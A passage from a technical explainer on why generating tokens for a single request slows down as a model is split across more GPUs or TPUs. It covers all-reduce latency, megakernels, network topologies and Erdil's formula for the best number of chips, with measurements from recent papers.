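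Double buffering removes the second barrier. The GPUs alternate between two areas of memory, so each all-reduce doesn't overwrite the results of the previous one. Once a GPU has received every other GPU's data for the second all-reduce, it can safely reuse the memory from the first, because the others must have finished reading it before starting the second.

Shen and colleagues also estimated how fast an all-reduce could possibly be on a GB200. At a minimum, a processor has to load its data from the GPU's cache, write it into the cache of another GPU, and the processor there has to load it again. A round trip to the cache takes 0.306 microseconds, and a write to another GPU takes 0.792, which gives

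$$2\times0.306+0.792=1.404\ \text{µs}$$

This bound leaves out the time for arithmetic and issuing instructions, and assumes that sending to many GPUs takes no longer than sending to one. The fastest version took about 7% longer than the bound with 2 GPUs and about 70% longer with 64, for a total of roughly 2.4 microseconds. Better software could therefore speed up combining results across 64 GPUs by less than a factor of two, unless someone finds a way to exchange them with fewer trips through the cache.

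At the bound, the 252 all-reduces that Llama 3.1 405B needs per token would take 0.35 milliseconds. At 5.11 microseconds each, they would take about 1.3 milliseconds, which alone would keep the model below 800 tokens per second.

Ordinary serving software has only partly adopted these methods. In NVIDIA's own tests, NCCL 2.27 cut the latency of small messages up to ninefold by using buffers that have the same address on every GPU. Shen and colleagues added their faster all-reduces to vLLM and served batches of 8 requests with texts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Compared with NCCL's older algorithms, this cut the time per output token by 7 to 13% on four GPUs and by 9 to 11% on eight.

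### The share of each token's time

Speeding up the exchanges can save at most the share of the time per token that they take up. Taneja and colleagues estimated this share by running a model with the all-reduces removed, so that each GPU carried on with its own partial result, which made the output useless. With Llama 3.1 8B on eight H200s, speed rose by 43%, which implies that the exchanges took 0.43 of the 1.43 milliseconds per token. With Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights per token, speed rose by 21%.

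With perfect scaling, eight GPUs would take an eighth of the one-GPU time, or 0.34 milliseconds. That leaves 0.66 milliseconds of overhead other than communication, so communication accounts for less than half of Llama's shortfall from perfect scaling.

Even the 0.34 includes some overhead, because a single GPU does not read its weights at full speed. At one byte per weight and the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second, reading 8 billion weights should take about 1.7 milliseconds. Separating this ideal reading time from everything else gives a clearer picture:

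| | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights at full bandwidth | 1.7 ms | 0.2 ms |
| All-reduces | none | 0.4 ms |
| Everything else | 1.1 ms | 0.8 ms |

Splitting the model eight ways cut the reading time to an eighth, but most of the other overhead remained. For a small model on eight GPUs, this overhead inside each chip takes longer than either the reading or the exchanges.

SiFAR, the system that Taneja and colleagues built, combines three techniques to shorten the exchanges. The percentages are the gains in tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs, adding one technique at a time:

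- Redundant pull gave 6.7%. The switch does the same additions eight times, once for each GPU, but for such short lists this takes hardly any longer than doing them once.
- Double buffering gave another 3.4% by removing the barrier after the transfer. It needs only 4 to 8 kilobytes of extra memory per token, but the serving software has to cooperate, because it would otherwise reuse the old buffer immediately.
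- Speculative reduction gave another 8.5%. Each GPU starts the transfer without waiting for the others to signal that they are ready. Alongside the data, the GPUs add up a set of counters, and if the total is wrong, at least one GPU was late and the all-reduce runs again.

The time for an 8-kilobyte all-reduce on eight GPUs fell from 5.11 to 2.44 microseconds. Llama ran 18.6% faster overall, taking about 1.2 milliseconds per token instead of 1.43. Its gain fell to 14.6% with 16,000 tokens of text and to 10.2% with four requests in a batch, because the exchanges between GPUs then make up a smaller share of the work. Qwen3.5-397B gained 13.1%.

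The speculative technique carries a small risk of error. If a GPU reads another's data too early, pauses, and then reads the counter after the other GPU has caught up, the check will pass with wrong data. Taneja and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely when the GPUs run the same fixed program. They found no errors in 100,000 decoding passes.

Their method works only if the GPUs reach each exchange at nearly the same moment. The formulas above assume this too, since they cover only the time after every GPU is ready. But in training, Devraj and colleagues found GPUs arriving at the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. GPUs in groups of eight could spend nearly 40% of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting for the slowest one. Most of the delay came from matrix multiplications that took longer on some GPUs than on others, even though the work was equal.

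Decoding one request involves far shorter multiplications, and Taneja and colleagues saw almost no difference in the GPUs' arrival times after the first all-reduce of each pass. Even so, about a third of the speculative transfers on eight GPUs started too early and had to run again. The GPUs evidently often arrive at slightly different times, but retries are so quick that together they reduced the gain by only 1.6 percentage points.

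The benefit can be much smaller on a busy server, as tests of flash-comm show. In one workload that Wang and colleagues profiled, all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds of a decoding pass, so removing them entirely could have saved at most 11.4%. They then served DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight B300s with 16 to 512 simultaneous requests and compared flash-comm with the all-reduce in SGLang, another open-source serving program. Flash-comm reduced the time per output token by 1.7 to 6.8%. The largest percentage reduction, from 4.38 to 4.08 milliseconds, came with 32 requests.

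The flash-comm tests did not cover serving one request at a time, and there is little reason to expect a gain in that case. Across all message sizes from 1 kilobyte to 16 megabytes, flash-comm's all-reduce was faster than SGLang's by a median of 28.8%. It was only 4.6% faster at 1 kilobyte, and slightly slower at some sizes between 4 and 16 kilobytes. SGLang already handles small messages in one step with little overhead. Flash-comm gains most at around a megabyte, where it replaces a two-step method with two barriers.

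SiFAR and flash-comm use quite different methods but take almost the same time for a small all-reduce on eight H200 GPUs, 2.44 and 2.46 microseconds. Shen and colleagues measured 2.37 microseconds on four GB200 GPUs. Together, these results suggest that about 2.4 microseconds is close to what careful software can achieve on current NVIDIA hardware.

### Doing other work during the exchange

The length of an exchange matters less when GPUs can do useful work during it. With a large batch, they can compute one half while they exchange results for the other, but a single request can't be divided this way.

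Another approach is to send parts of a result before the rest is ready. A GPU computes a large matrix product in blocks, called tiles, and can send the first tiles while it works on later ones. A small batch produces so few tiles that the GPU computes them all at once, and they finish at about the same time. Taneja and colleagues tried this approach with the last matrix of the feed-forward step in Llama 3.1 8B, split across eight GPUs. At small batch sizes, it was no faster than computing first and sending afterwards, and sometimes slower. It helped only at very large batch sizes, such as 2,048.

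Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, tested the idea more widely, with two Qwen3 models on eight H100s and batches of 1 to 256. They tuned the overlapping and ordinary versions separately for each case. Overlapping was more than 1% faster in 11 of 48 cases and more than 1% slower in 31. It was never clearly faster when the multiplication was much shorter than the exchange. Ten of the 11 faster cases involved the last feed-forward matrix, which is larger than the attention output matrix but produces the same amount of data to send. A bigger model gives each GPU more to do between exchanges, so overlapping might help somewhat even at small batch sizes.

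The slowdowns occur because sending data occupies some of the GPU's processors, which leaves fewer for the multiplication. In one case, the multiplication was split into 128 tiles, which the H100's 132 processors could compute in a single round. With 16 processors reserved for communication, the remaining 116 needed a second round, and the multiplication took 7.2 microseconds instead of 4.9.

For a single request, the GPU can start loading the weights for the next step during an exchange, as many as fit on the chip. It doesn't have to wait for the sum because these weights don't depend on the token. SiFAR's test software already did this where possible, so the 0.43 milliseconds of all-reduce time is what remained despite the overlap. In a mixture-of-experts model, the GPU can't load the experts' weights early, because the router uses the result of the all-reduce to choose the experts.

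### Kernels and megakernels

The overhead inside each GPU comes largely from how software hands out the work. Conventional software runs a pass as a sequence of kernels, small programs that each carry out one or a few operations. On an H100, vLLM and SGLang launch 280 to 448 kernels per token, according to *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), and a decoding pass takes 1.06 to 1.45 times as long as it would in a single program that moves the same amount of data.

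*Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for the lost time. A new kernel normally can't start until every processor has finished the previous one. Launching it takes about 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 if the GPU replays a recorded sequence of launches (a CUDA graph). The processors then wait for the first weights to arrive from memory. For Llama 3.2 1B on one H100, the memory bandwidth would allow about 1,350 passes per second. If each of the 112 kernels in its layers loses 5 microseconds, the rate drops to about 770.

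Tensor parallelism shrinks each kernel's share of the weights but does not reduce the number of kernels. A few microseconds lost per kernel therefore matter more with every chip added, as does the fixed latency of the all-reduces.

Spector and colleagues avoided the gaps with a megakernel, a single program that runs the whole pass. Each processor works through a list of tasks prepared in advance. When a processor finishes a task, it increases a counter in memory, and any task that needs the result waits until the counter reaches the right value. Meanwhile, the processor can load weights for its next task. On an H100, the megakernel used 78% of the memory bandwidth, compared with at most 50% for vLLM and SGLang.

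Even a megakernel has fixed costs. On a B200, Spector and colleagues measured about 600 microseconds per pass, roughly twice the limit set by the memory bandwidth:

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Storing and loading intermediate results, and waiting for them | 250 µs |
| Arithmetic | 200 µs |
| Waiting for weights | 30 µs |
| Synchronisation within each processor | 40 µs |
| Setup and other overhead | 80 µs |

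The largest item resembles a small all-reduce, because the processors within one GPU also have to pass results to each other between steps. They do this through memory that takes about half a microsecond to read or write. With several GPUs, this exchange within each chip is needed in addition to the one between chips.

The gains from megakernels persist in a complete serving system. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) reports 292 tokens per second for one request on one H100, versus 185 for vLLM. The bandwidth limit is about 470 tokens per second for this model, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, at two bytes each. Much of the gain came from letting idle processors start on later tasks, which is easier in this model because its attention and feed-forward steps don't depend on each other.

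However, most of this gain may not require a single program. Qiang and colleagues split the megakernel for Llama 3.2 1B into separate kernels and ran them on an H100. With ordinary launches, the GPU was idle for about 1 microsecond at each of the 80 boundaries between kernels. When they used an NVIDIA feature that lets a kernel start up and load weights before the previous one has finished, the separate kernels were 5.7% faster than a corrected version of the megakernel.

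The original megakernel could read old data because a processor could see that a counter had changed before it could see the new data. Qiang and colleagues reproduced such errors in a test of the signalling method. Guaranteeing the right order took extra time, particularly while the memory was busy loading weights in advance. The separate kernels took 3.4% longer than the original megakernel, which lacked this guarantee. SiFAR's test software extends the same megakernel. If it kept the original signals, a safe version would take somewhat longer than 1.43 milliseconds per token, and the all-reduces would make up a slightly smaller share of that time.

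## What changes when the chips no longer share one switch?

In systems built from H100s, the scale-up group is usually one server with eight GPUs, and NVLink messages between them pass through one switch. To use more GPUs for the same answer, operators have to connect servers through a second network, either InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the ordinary data-centre network.

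The second network has much less bandwidth. Erdil gives 450 gigabytes per second for each H100 over NVLink and 50 between servers. The gap is at least as wide for Google's newest tensor processing units (TPUs), its own AI chips. Each TPU's links to other chips in its group carry 19.2 terabits per second, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) gives 47 petabits per second for the network beyond the group, which serves 134,000 training chips, or about 0.35 terabits per second for each chip.

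For a single request, however, the lower bandwidth hardly matters, because the fixed delay is much longer than the time it takes to send the data. In Llama 3.1 70B, each GPU contributes 16 kilobytes to an all-reduce, which an H100 can send in 0.04 microseconds over NVLink or 0.33 microseconds through its network card.

### Where the delay comes from

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek timed messages of 64 bytes, which are so short that bandwidth plays no part:

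| Link | Through one switch | Between servers on different switches |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | 2.8 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Ethernet (RoCE) | 3.6 µs | 5.6 µs |
| NVLink, within a server | 3.33 µs | – |

RoCE is a form of Ethernet in which network cards write directly into the memory of other servers. In a two-layer network, a message between servers on different switches goes up to a second-layer switch and back down, so it crosses three switches instead of one. Each extra switch, with its cable, adds about 0.45 microseconds on InfiniBand and 1 microsecond on Ethernet.

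Larger networks need more layers of switches. With 64-port switches, two layers connect 2,048 GPUs and three connect 65,536, but with three layers a message may cross five switches. DeepSeek avoided the third layer by building eight separate two-layer networks, one for each GPU position in a server, which together can connect 16,384 GPUs. Messages between these networks have to pass through a server, which adds delay.

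The NVLink figure is surprisingly high, probably because it was timed from the server's ordinary processor (CPU), which has to start the transfer. Shen and colleagues measured on a GB200 that data takes about 0.8 microseconds to arrive when one GPU writes directly into another's cache.

Data sent between servers must also pass through a network card, which adds work. Traditionally, the GPU signals a program on the CPU when data is ready, and that program writes instructions for the card and triggers the transfer. DeepSeek uses a feature called IBGDA, which lets the GPU instruct the card directly. Data normally travels between the GPU and the card over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a server, which other traffic can fill. For example, messages to other servers may have to wait while the server moves KV caches from CPU memory to the GPUs. Zhao and colleagues suggest building the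 network card into the same package as the GPU.

Some of the remaining delay comes from the protocol, since the receiver has to know that all the data has arrived and in what order. Error-correcting codes on fast links also add delay, because the receiver has to collect a whole block of data before checking it. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre, so 100 metres add only half a microsecond, about as much as one InfiniBand switch.

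### The estimate in NVIDIA's library

NVIDIA's NCCL library contains estimates of such delays, which it uses to choose between algorithms. Erdil derived an approximate formula from them for an all-reduce in which the servers form a tree:

$$T\approx 6.8+1.2\,(g-1)+10\,\log_2 s\quad\text{microseconds}$$

Here g is the number of GPUs per server and s is the number of servers. The GPUs in each server pass their partial results along a chain, adding as they go. The servers then combine their sums level by level up the tree, and the total travels back down the same way. Doubling the number of servers adds a level, and each level requires one message up and one down. The formula therefore implies about 5 microseconds for a message between servers and 0.6 microseconds for a step between GPUs in the same server.

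A model with 80 layers and two all-reduces per layer needs 160 exchanges per token:

| GPUs | Servers | One all-reduce | 160 all-reduces | Upper limit from exchanges alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 15.2 µs | 2.4 ms | 411 tokens/s |
| 16 | 2 | 25.2 µs | 4.0 ms | 248 tokens/s |
| 64 | 8 | 45.2 µs | 7.2 ms | 138 tokens/s |

Splitting a model with 70 gigabytes of weights across 64 H100s instead of eight would cut the time spent reading weights by about 2.3 milliseconds per token but, by this estimate, add 4.8 milliseconds of exchanges between chips.

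Erdil's own model assumes the split along both dimensions, so each all-reduce involves only some of the chips. For 64 GPUs in eight servers, it uses the square root of each number, or 8 GPUs in about 2.8 servers. The formula then gives 24 microseconds per all-reduce, but there are four exchanges per layer instead of two, so the total is 7.7 milliseconds per token, slightly more than with the simpler split.

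These figures are for the standard library, NCCL, and tuned code is much faster. The formula gives 15.2 microseconds for eight GPUs in one server, while the all-reduce that Taneja and colleagues built takes 2.44 microseconds. The formula seems about right for NCCL itself. It gives 10.4 microseconds for four GPUs, and Shen and colleagues measured 11.0 with NCCL's ring algorithm on four GPUs of a GB200 system.

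### Measurements across servers

Tests on supercomputers confirm that with standard software, tensor parallelism across servers soon stops helping. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on Perlmutter, an American machine whose servers each have four A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. Slingshot, an Ethernet-based network, connects the servers. In the tests, Llama 3.1 70B ran on 4 to 32 GPUs and wrote 3,072 tokens for each of 8 or 32 prompts.

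Two servers were faster than one, but beyond 16 GPUs, the time to finish stayed about the same or rose. From 8 GPUs to 16 (two servers to four), the time spent on communication grew about 1.6-fold, which cancelled the gain from dividing the computation. The NCCL formula predicts 1.5-fold growth for this step. Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern on 16 to 128 GPUs.

Using tensor parallelism within each server and a pipeline between servers reduced communication, but decoding became slower as the researchers added GPUs. A pipeline has to divide the batch to keep its stages busy, and dividing a small batch does little to shorten the computation for each part. In a test with one large matrix and 32 requests, halving the number of requests shortened the multiplication only from 0.614 to 0.574 milliseconds, while halving the matrix, as tensor parallelism does, shortened it to 0.359 milliseconds.

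Part of the problem was NCCL. For lists of 512 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, it took 1.5 to 2 times as long between servers as MPI, the usual communication software of supercomputers. Singhania and colleagues therefore wrote their own all-reduce, called NVRAR, which works in three phases:

1. The GPUs in each server divide the adding among themselves, so that each has the server's sum for one part of the list.
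2. Each GPU swaps its part with the matching GPU in a partner server, and both add what they receive. They repeat this with a different partner in every round, and each round doubles the number of servers included in the sum.
3. The GPUs in each server share the finished parts.

With eight servers, NVRAR needs three rounds, while a tree needs six messages in a row. NVRAR also attaches a flag to every piece of data, as NCCL's low-latency protocol does, and numbers its all-reduces so that servers don't need a barrier after each one.

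For lists of 256 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, NVRAR was up to 1.9 times as fast as NCCL on Perlmutter and up to 3.5 times as fast on Vista, which has one GPU per server and an InfiniBand network. With NVRAR, Llama 3.1 405B ran 1.17 to 1.72 times as fast on Perlmutter. Combining 1 megabyte across 16 of Perlmutter's GPUs still took 152 microseconds with the best settings listed, while flash-comm takes 7 microseconds on eight much newer B300s in one server.

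It is less clear how much NVRAR would help a single request, which sends only 16 kilobytes per all-reduce with the 70-billion-weight model. The smallest lists in these tests were 64 kilobytes. When the GPUs on Perlmutter ran nothing but all-reduces, NVRAR was slower than NCCL at 64 and 128 kilobytes, partly because the GPU has to launch three phases. Yet with the model running on 32 GPUs and lists of 128 kilobytes, NVRAR made decoding 1.3 times as fast, because the GPUs had other computation to do while they waited for their partners to be ready.

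### From 8 chips to 72 and beyond

Chip makers have mostly dealt with the slow second network by enlarging the scale-up group, so that fewer exchanges use it. NVIDIA went from eight GPUs in a server to 72 in a rack with the GB200 NVL72. On such systems, Shen and colleagues ran small all-reduces across 64 GPUs in roughly 2.4 microseconds. At that rate, 160 exchanges take about 0.4 milliseconds, whereas the formula gives 7.2 milliseconds for eight separate servers. Tuned code would narrow this gap but could hardly close it, because DeepSeek needed at least 2.8 microseconds to send one 64-byte message over InfiniBand, longer than a complete all-reduce among 64 GPUs in a rack.

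The largest groups now contain thousands of chips, though not all of these systems are available yet:

| System | Chips in one group | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Shipping |
| NVIDIA Kyber NVL144 | 144 | Reportedly delayed from 2027 to 2028 |
| Google TPU 8i (mainly for inference) | 1,152 | Announced in April 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t (mainly for training) | 9,600 | Announced in April 2026 |

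NVIDIA announced on 1 December 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. That would be more than 72,000 GPUs a month if all the racks were NVL72s. The next step up, Kyber, is less certain. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has delayed Kyber, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, and adds that the company has dropped another design, NVL72×2. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to questions about the company's plans in July. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company called its roadmap "intact" but did not address the reported delay.

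At the April announcement, Google Cloud promised customers access to both TPUs "soon". *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) describes two more systems that Google added in November. Other companies are also building large groups of chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips, Amazon's Trainium3 servers connect up to 144, and AMD designed its Helios rack for 72.

The number of chips in a group says little about latency unless one also knows how they are connected. Google's training chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, called a torus. Each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, and a message to a distant chip passes through the chips in between. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around in every direction:

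$$\frac{8}{2}+\frac{8}{2}+\frac{16}{2}=16\ \text{hops}$$

This suits training, in which most messages go to neighbours. Google chose a different layout, Boardfly, for the TPU 8i. Each board holds four chips, eight boards, each linked directly to all the others, form a group, and 36 groups form the whole system. With the same 1,024 chips, no message needs more than seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi say latency is up to 50% lower for workloads that communicate a lot. This is a ratio, so it can't be compared directly with NVIDIA's 2.4 microseconds.

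### Copper and optical links

NVIDIA's 72 GPUs share a rack largely because of the cables. At the data rates of current chip-to-chip links, a signal in a copper cable becomes too weak after a metre or two. Chips connected by copper therefore have to sit close together, and the rack has to power and cool them all. Longer links need optical fibre, with a device at each end that converts between electrical signals and light. These devices cost money, use power and sometimes fail.

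The TPU 8i uses copper to connect the eight boards of a group and fibre to connect the 36 groups. The fibres run through optical circuit switches, which redirect the light itself. These switches don't have to turn the light back into electrical signals and read each packet's address, as an ordinary switch does, so they add hardly any delay beyond that of the extra fibre. They take time to rearrange, so they can't choose a new path for each packet, but operators can use them to work around a broken chip. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Google does this with the TPU 8t by dropping the failed chip, switching in a spare and restarting from saved data.

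Another approach, co-packaged optics, puts the converters in the same package as the chip. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for its bandwidth and energy efficiency. Signals travel at roughly the same speed in fibre as in copper, so optics speeds up a single request mainly by letting more chips join the fast group. The hops and the chips themselves still add delay.

### Designing networks for latency first

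Ma and Patterson, both at Google, argue that engineers have optimised these networks for the wrong thing. Before large language models, inference in data centres usually ran on one chip, and only training needed a supercomputer. Training sends large messages, so designers aimed for bandwidth. Inference now needs many chips as well, but when the batches are small, so are the messages. Ma and Patterson conclude that for frequent small messages in a large network, latency matters more than bandwidth, and they propose several changes:

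- Connect the chips in layouts with fewer hops, such as trees or dragonflies (in which groups of chips have direct links to other groups), even if this lowers the bandwidth.
- Let the network do the adding in an all-reduce, and also the dispatch and collection of tokens for mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA's switches can already add, and some Ethernet switches have recently gained similar abilities.
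- Put small incoming messages directly into the chip's SRAM instead of its external memory, and place the arithmetic units close to the network connection.
- Keep spare chips nearby, so that a failure doesn't force the system to move the work to a distant machine.
- Stop waiting for late messages after a set time, and continue with made-up data or an earlier result.

Chips with more memory would indirectly speed up a model, because it would need fewer chips and its messages would take fewer hops.

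The TPU 8i, announced three months after the article, includes versions of the first three. Its network layout, Boardfly, is based on dragonfly. The chip also has a separate unit for exchanges beside the network links. According to ServeTheHome, this means partial results don't have to travel to the main processors, and the chip avoids reading and writing HBM. Gupta and Mugazambi say the unit cuts the on-chip part of the delay to a fifth.

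The last proposal is the most doubtful. In tensor parallelism, every message contains part of a sum, so leaving one out makes the sum wrong. A model might tolerate an occasional error, but Ma and Patterson don't test whether it does. They suggest the proposal only for cases where inference doesn't need perfect communication.

Their argument for putting latency first is also weaker for large batches. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek serves many requests with expert parallelism, and transferring the data alone takes about 120 microseconds per exchange at 50 gigabytes per second. Doubling the bandwidth would save 60 microseconds, while halving a 4-microsecond network delay would save 2. An operator who sells cheap tokens would therefore choose a different network from one who sells fast tokens. Google intends the TPU 8i for both, and Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists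 doubled link bandwidth alongside the shorter paths.

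## Is there a number of chips beyond which the answer slows down?

Each chip added to a group saves less time reading the weights than the one before. Going from one chip to two halves the reading time, while going from 64 to 65 saves almost nothing. If exchanges also take longer in a larger group, an extra chip will at some point add more time than it saves, and the answer will slow down. Erdil, of the research organisation Epoch AI, calculated that point for several models. It depends on how quickly the exchange time grows with the number of chips. The exchange time grows a lot on a ring or between servers, but very little among chips that share one switch.

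### Speed without latency

*How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) contains an argument that, latency aside, a model can run as fast as anyone is willing to pay for. Suppose each GPU holds a square block of a weight matrix, with m numbers on each side, and processes b requests at once. At two bytes per number, it has to move

$$2m^2+4mb\ \text{bytes}\qquad\text{and do}\qquad 2m^2b\ \text{operations.}$$

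The first term is the block of weights, and the second is the inputs and outputs. Halving both m and b cuts the bytes to a quarter and the operations to an eighth. If moving the bytes takes at least as long as the arithmetic, the multiplication now takes a quarter of the time.

With smaller blocks, four times as many GPUs share the matrix. Each works for a quarter of the time, so a pass costs the same as before, but it serves only half as many requests. Each token therefore costs twice as much and arrives four times as fast. An operator could take this step repeatedly, quadrupling the speed each time the cost doubles.

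Steinhardt left latency out of the calculation but expected it to eventually end the speedup from adding chips. Steinhardt estimates that one matrix multiplication on an A100 takes about 1 microsecond of computation at full utilisation, plus about 1.5 microseconds of latency. Spreading the work over more chips, at a tenth of the utilisation, would cut the computation time a hundredfold, to about 0.01 microseconds. But the latency would remain, so the whole multiplication would be less than twice as fast.

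Steinhardt estimated that each multiplication takes 4 to 5 microseconds, allowing for latency and realistic utilisation. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind, needs 160 of them in sequence, which gives about 0.7 milliseconds per pass, or 1,400 tokens per second. Erdil's simple model gives 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, which is the same size. The estimates differ mainly because Steinhardt used the same latency for any number of GPUs, while Erdil assumed that latency grows with the number of GPUs.

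### The best number of chips

Erdil's simple version uses the split along both dimensions, in which each of N chips combines its results with only about √N chips, including itself. If those chips form a ring, an all-reduce takes 2(√N − 1) steps, or hops. For a model with L layers, n exchanges per layer and a time h per hop, the time per token is

$$t(N)=2Lnh\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right)+\frac{R}{N}$$

Here R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The formula leaves out the time spent on arithmetic, which hardly matters for a single request.

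The exchange term grows with N and the reading term shrinks. The total is lowest where one more chip adds as much exchange time as it saves in reading, which is where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{Lnh}{\sqrt{N}}=\frac{R}{N^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad N^*=\left(\frac{R}{Lnh}\right)^{2/3}$$

Putting this number back into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

$$t^*=3\,(Lnh)^{2/3}R^{1/3}-2Lnh$$

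(If N* comes out below 1, the model is so small that a single chip is fastest.)

At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which one H100 reads in about 42 milliseconds. The model has 80 layers with four exchanges each, and Erdil assumes 1 microsecond per hop, so Lnh is 0.32 milliseconds. Dividing 42 by 0.32 and raising the result to the power of two thirds gives about 26 GPUs. The shortest time is then about 4.3 milliseconds, or 234 tokens per second:

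| GPUs | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | none | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 32 | 1.3 ms | 3.0 ms | 232 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 |

The speed changes little around the optimum of 26 GPUs, so an operator can use 16 or 32 instead, which can divide the model's matrices evenly, unlike 26. Using 16 lowers the speed by only about 6% and saves ten GPUs.

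This result depends on splitting the model along both dimensions. If all the GPUs formed a single ring, with the simpler split and two exchanges per layer, the best number would be about 12 and the speed about 140 tokens per second. Steinhardt's estimate for Chinchilla, by contrast, implies at least 512 GPUs. By Erdil's formula, exchanges among that many would take nearly 14 milliseconds per token, about twenty times as long as Steinhardt estimates for the entire forward pass.

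Erdil gives these maximum speeds for other models on H100s, all at 16 bits per weight and with short texts:

| Model | Best number of GPUs | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 |

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so the last row relies on a 2023 report about it. Erdil expected real speeds to be lower in every row, especially for small models, because an exchange takes some fixed time in addition to the time for its hops. In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and Llama 3 8B at about 400.

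### Depth, width and faster memory

For a large model, the last term in the formula for the shortest time is small, which leaves

$$t^*\approx 3\,(Lnh)^{2/3}R^{1/3}$$

This is why a deep model is slower than a wide one of the same size. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the exchanges between chips and the weights to be read, so each token takes twice as long. Doubling the width quadruples the weights but adds no exchanges, and more chips can share the extra reading, so the time per token grows by only 59%.

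Developers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. In one family of dense models, the number of layers grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. If layers grow at that rate, the time per token grows as the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights generates text half as fast.

The time per token depends only on the cube root of R, so doubling the memory bandwidth shortens it by about 20%. Storing each weight in half as many bytes has the same effect. Halving the time per hop helps more and would shorten the time per token by 37%. For Llama 3 70B, the complete formula gives a reduction of 24% from doubling the memory bandwidth and 35% from halving the time per hop.

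Erdil cites Groq's chips as evidence. They read their on-chip memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM, yet in 2024 Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the best provider using NVIDIA chips. The cube root of 24 is about 2.9, near the top of that range. The comparison is loose because Groq's chips also differ in how they communicate and how many of them share a model.

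### The PaLM measurements

Erdil's main check of the square-root rule uses measurements from 2022. Pope and colleagues ran Google's PaLM models on up to 256 TPU v4 chips and plotted the time per token against the cost. Erdil takes the shortest times from that chart:

| Model | Shortest time per token | Square-root rule, starting from 4 ms |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4 ms | – |
| PaLM 62B | 13 ms | 11 ms |
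| PaLM 540B | 32 ms | 33 ms |

Erdil's formula matches the chart closely, but this is not much of an independent test because the formula explains a pattern that was already known. Pope and colleagues had described the same chart as showing an "approximately square-root relationship".

For the same split along both dimensions, Pope and colleagues calculated that communication time falls in proportion to 1/√N, and they concluded that adding chips would keep making the model faster. In Erdil's formula, communication time instead grows roughly as √N. The results differ because Pope and colleagues counted the bytes each chip sends, which decrease as each chip's block gets smaller, while Erdil counted the hops, which increase with the number of chips in each ring. Bytes matter most for large batches, such as the 512 requests Pope and colleagues used to compare their layouts, but hops matter far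 more for a single request.

Their fastest results suggest that the time spent moving bytes doesn't fully explain the time per token, even at smaller batches. With 64 requests and 64 chips, PaLM 540B took 28.5 milliseconds per token at one byte per weight. The chips could have read their weights in about 7 milliseconds at full bandwidth, and the formula of Pope and colleagues gives a total of about 1 millisecond for sending the data for the feed-forward steps. Fixed delays probably account for a good part of the remaining 20 milliseconds or so, along with memory and arithmetic units running below full speed.

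Erdil also compared the rule with commercial speeds from 2024. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule gives 135 for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion. These figures were consistent with the speeds of leading providers using NVIDIA chips, but providers also consider cost when choosing a speed, so these may not have been the fastest speeds possible. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, because the simple model leaves out several effects that should slow large models further and that apparently happen to cancel out.

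### The fuller model

Erdil then built a more detailed model that includes the KV cache, mixture-of-experts models, limited bandwidth between chips, and pipeline and expert parallelism. It assumes the H100 reaches 75% of its listed memory bandwidth and 70% of its listed arithmetic rate. It replaces the 1-microsecond hops with the delays from NVIDIA's NCCL library and adds 4 microseconds for each kernel launch.

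The maximum speeds from this model all assume speculative decoding, with Llama 3 8B guessing the tokens and the large model accepting each guess with a probability of 80%:

| Model on H100s | Bits per weight | Best number of GPUs | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 14 | 215 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 16 | 125 | 199 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 24 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 48 | 122 |
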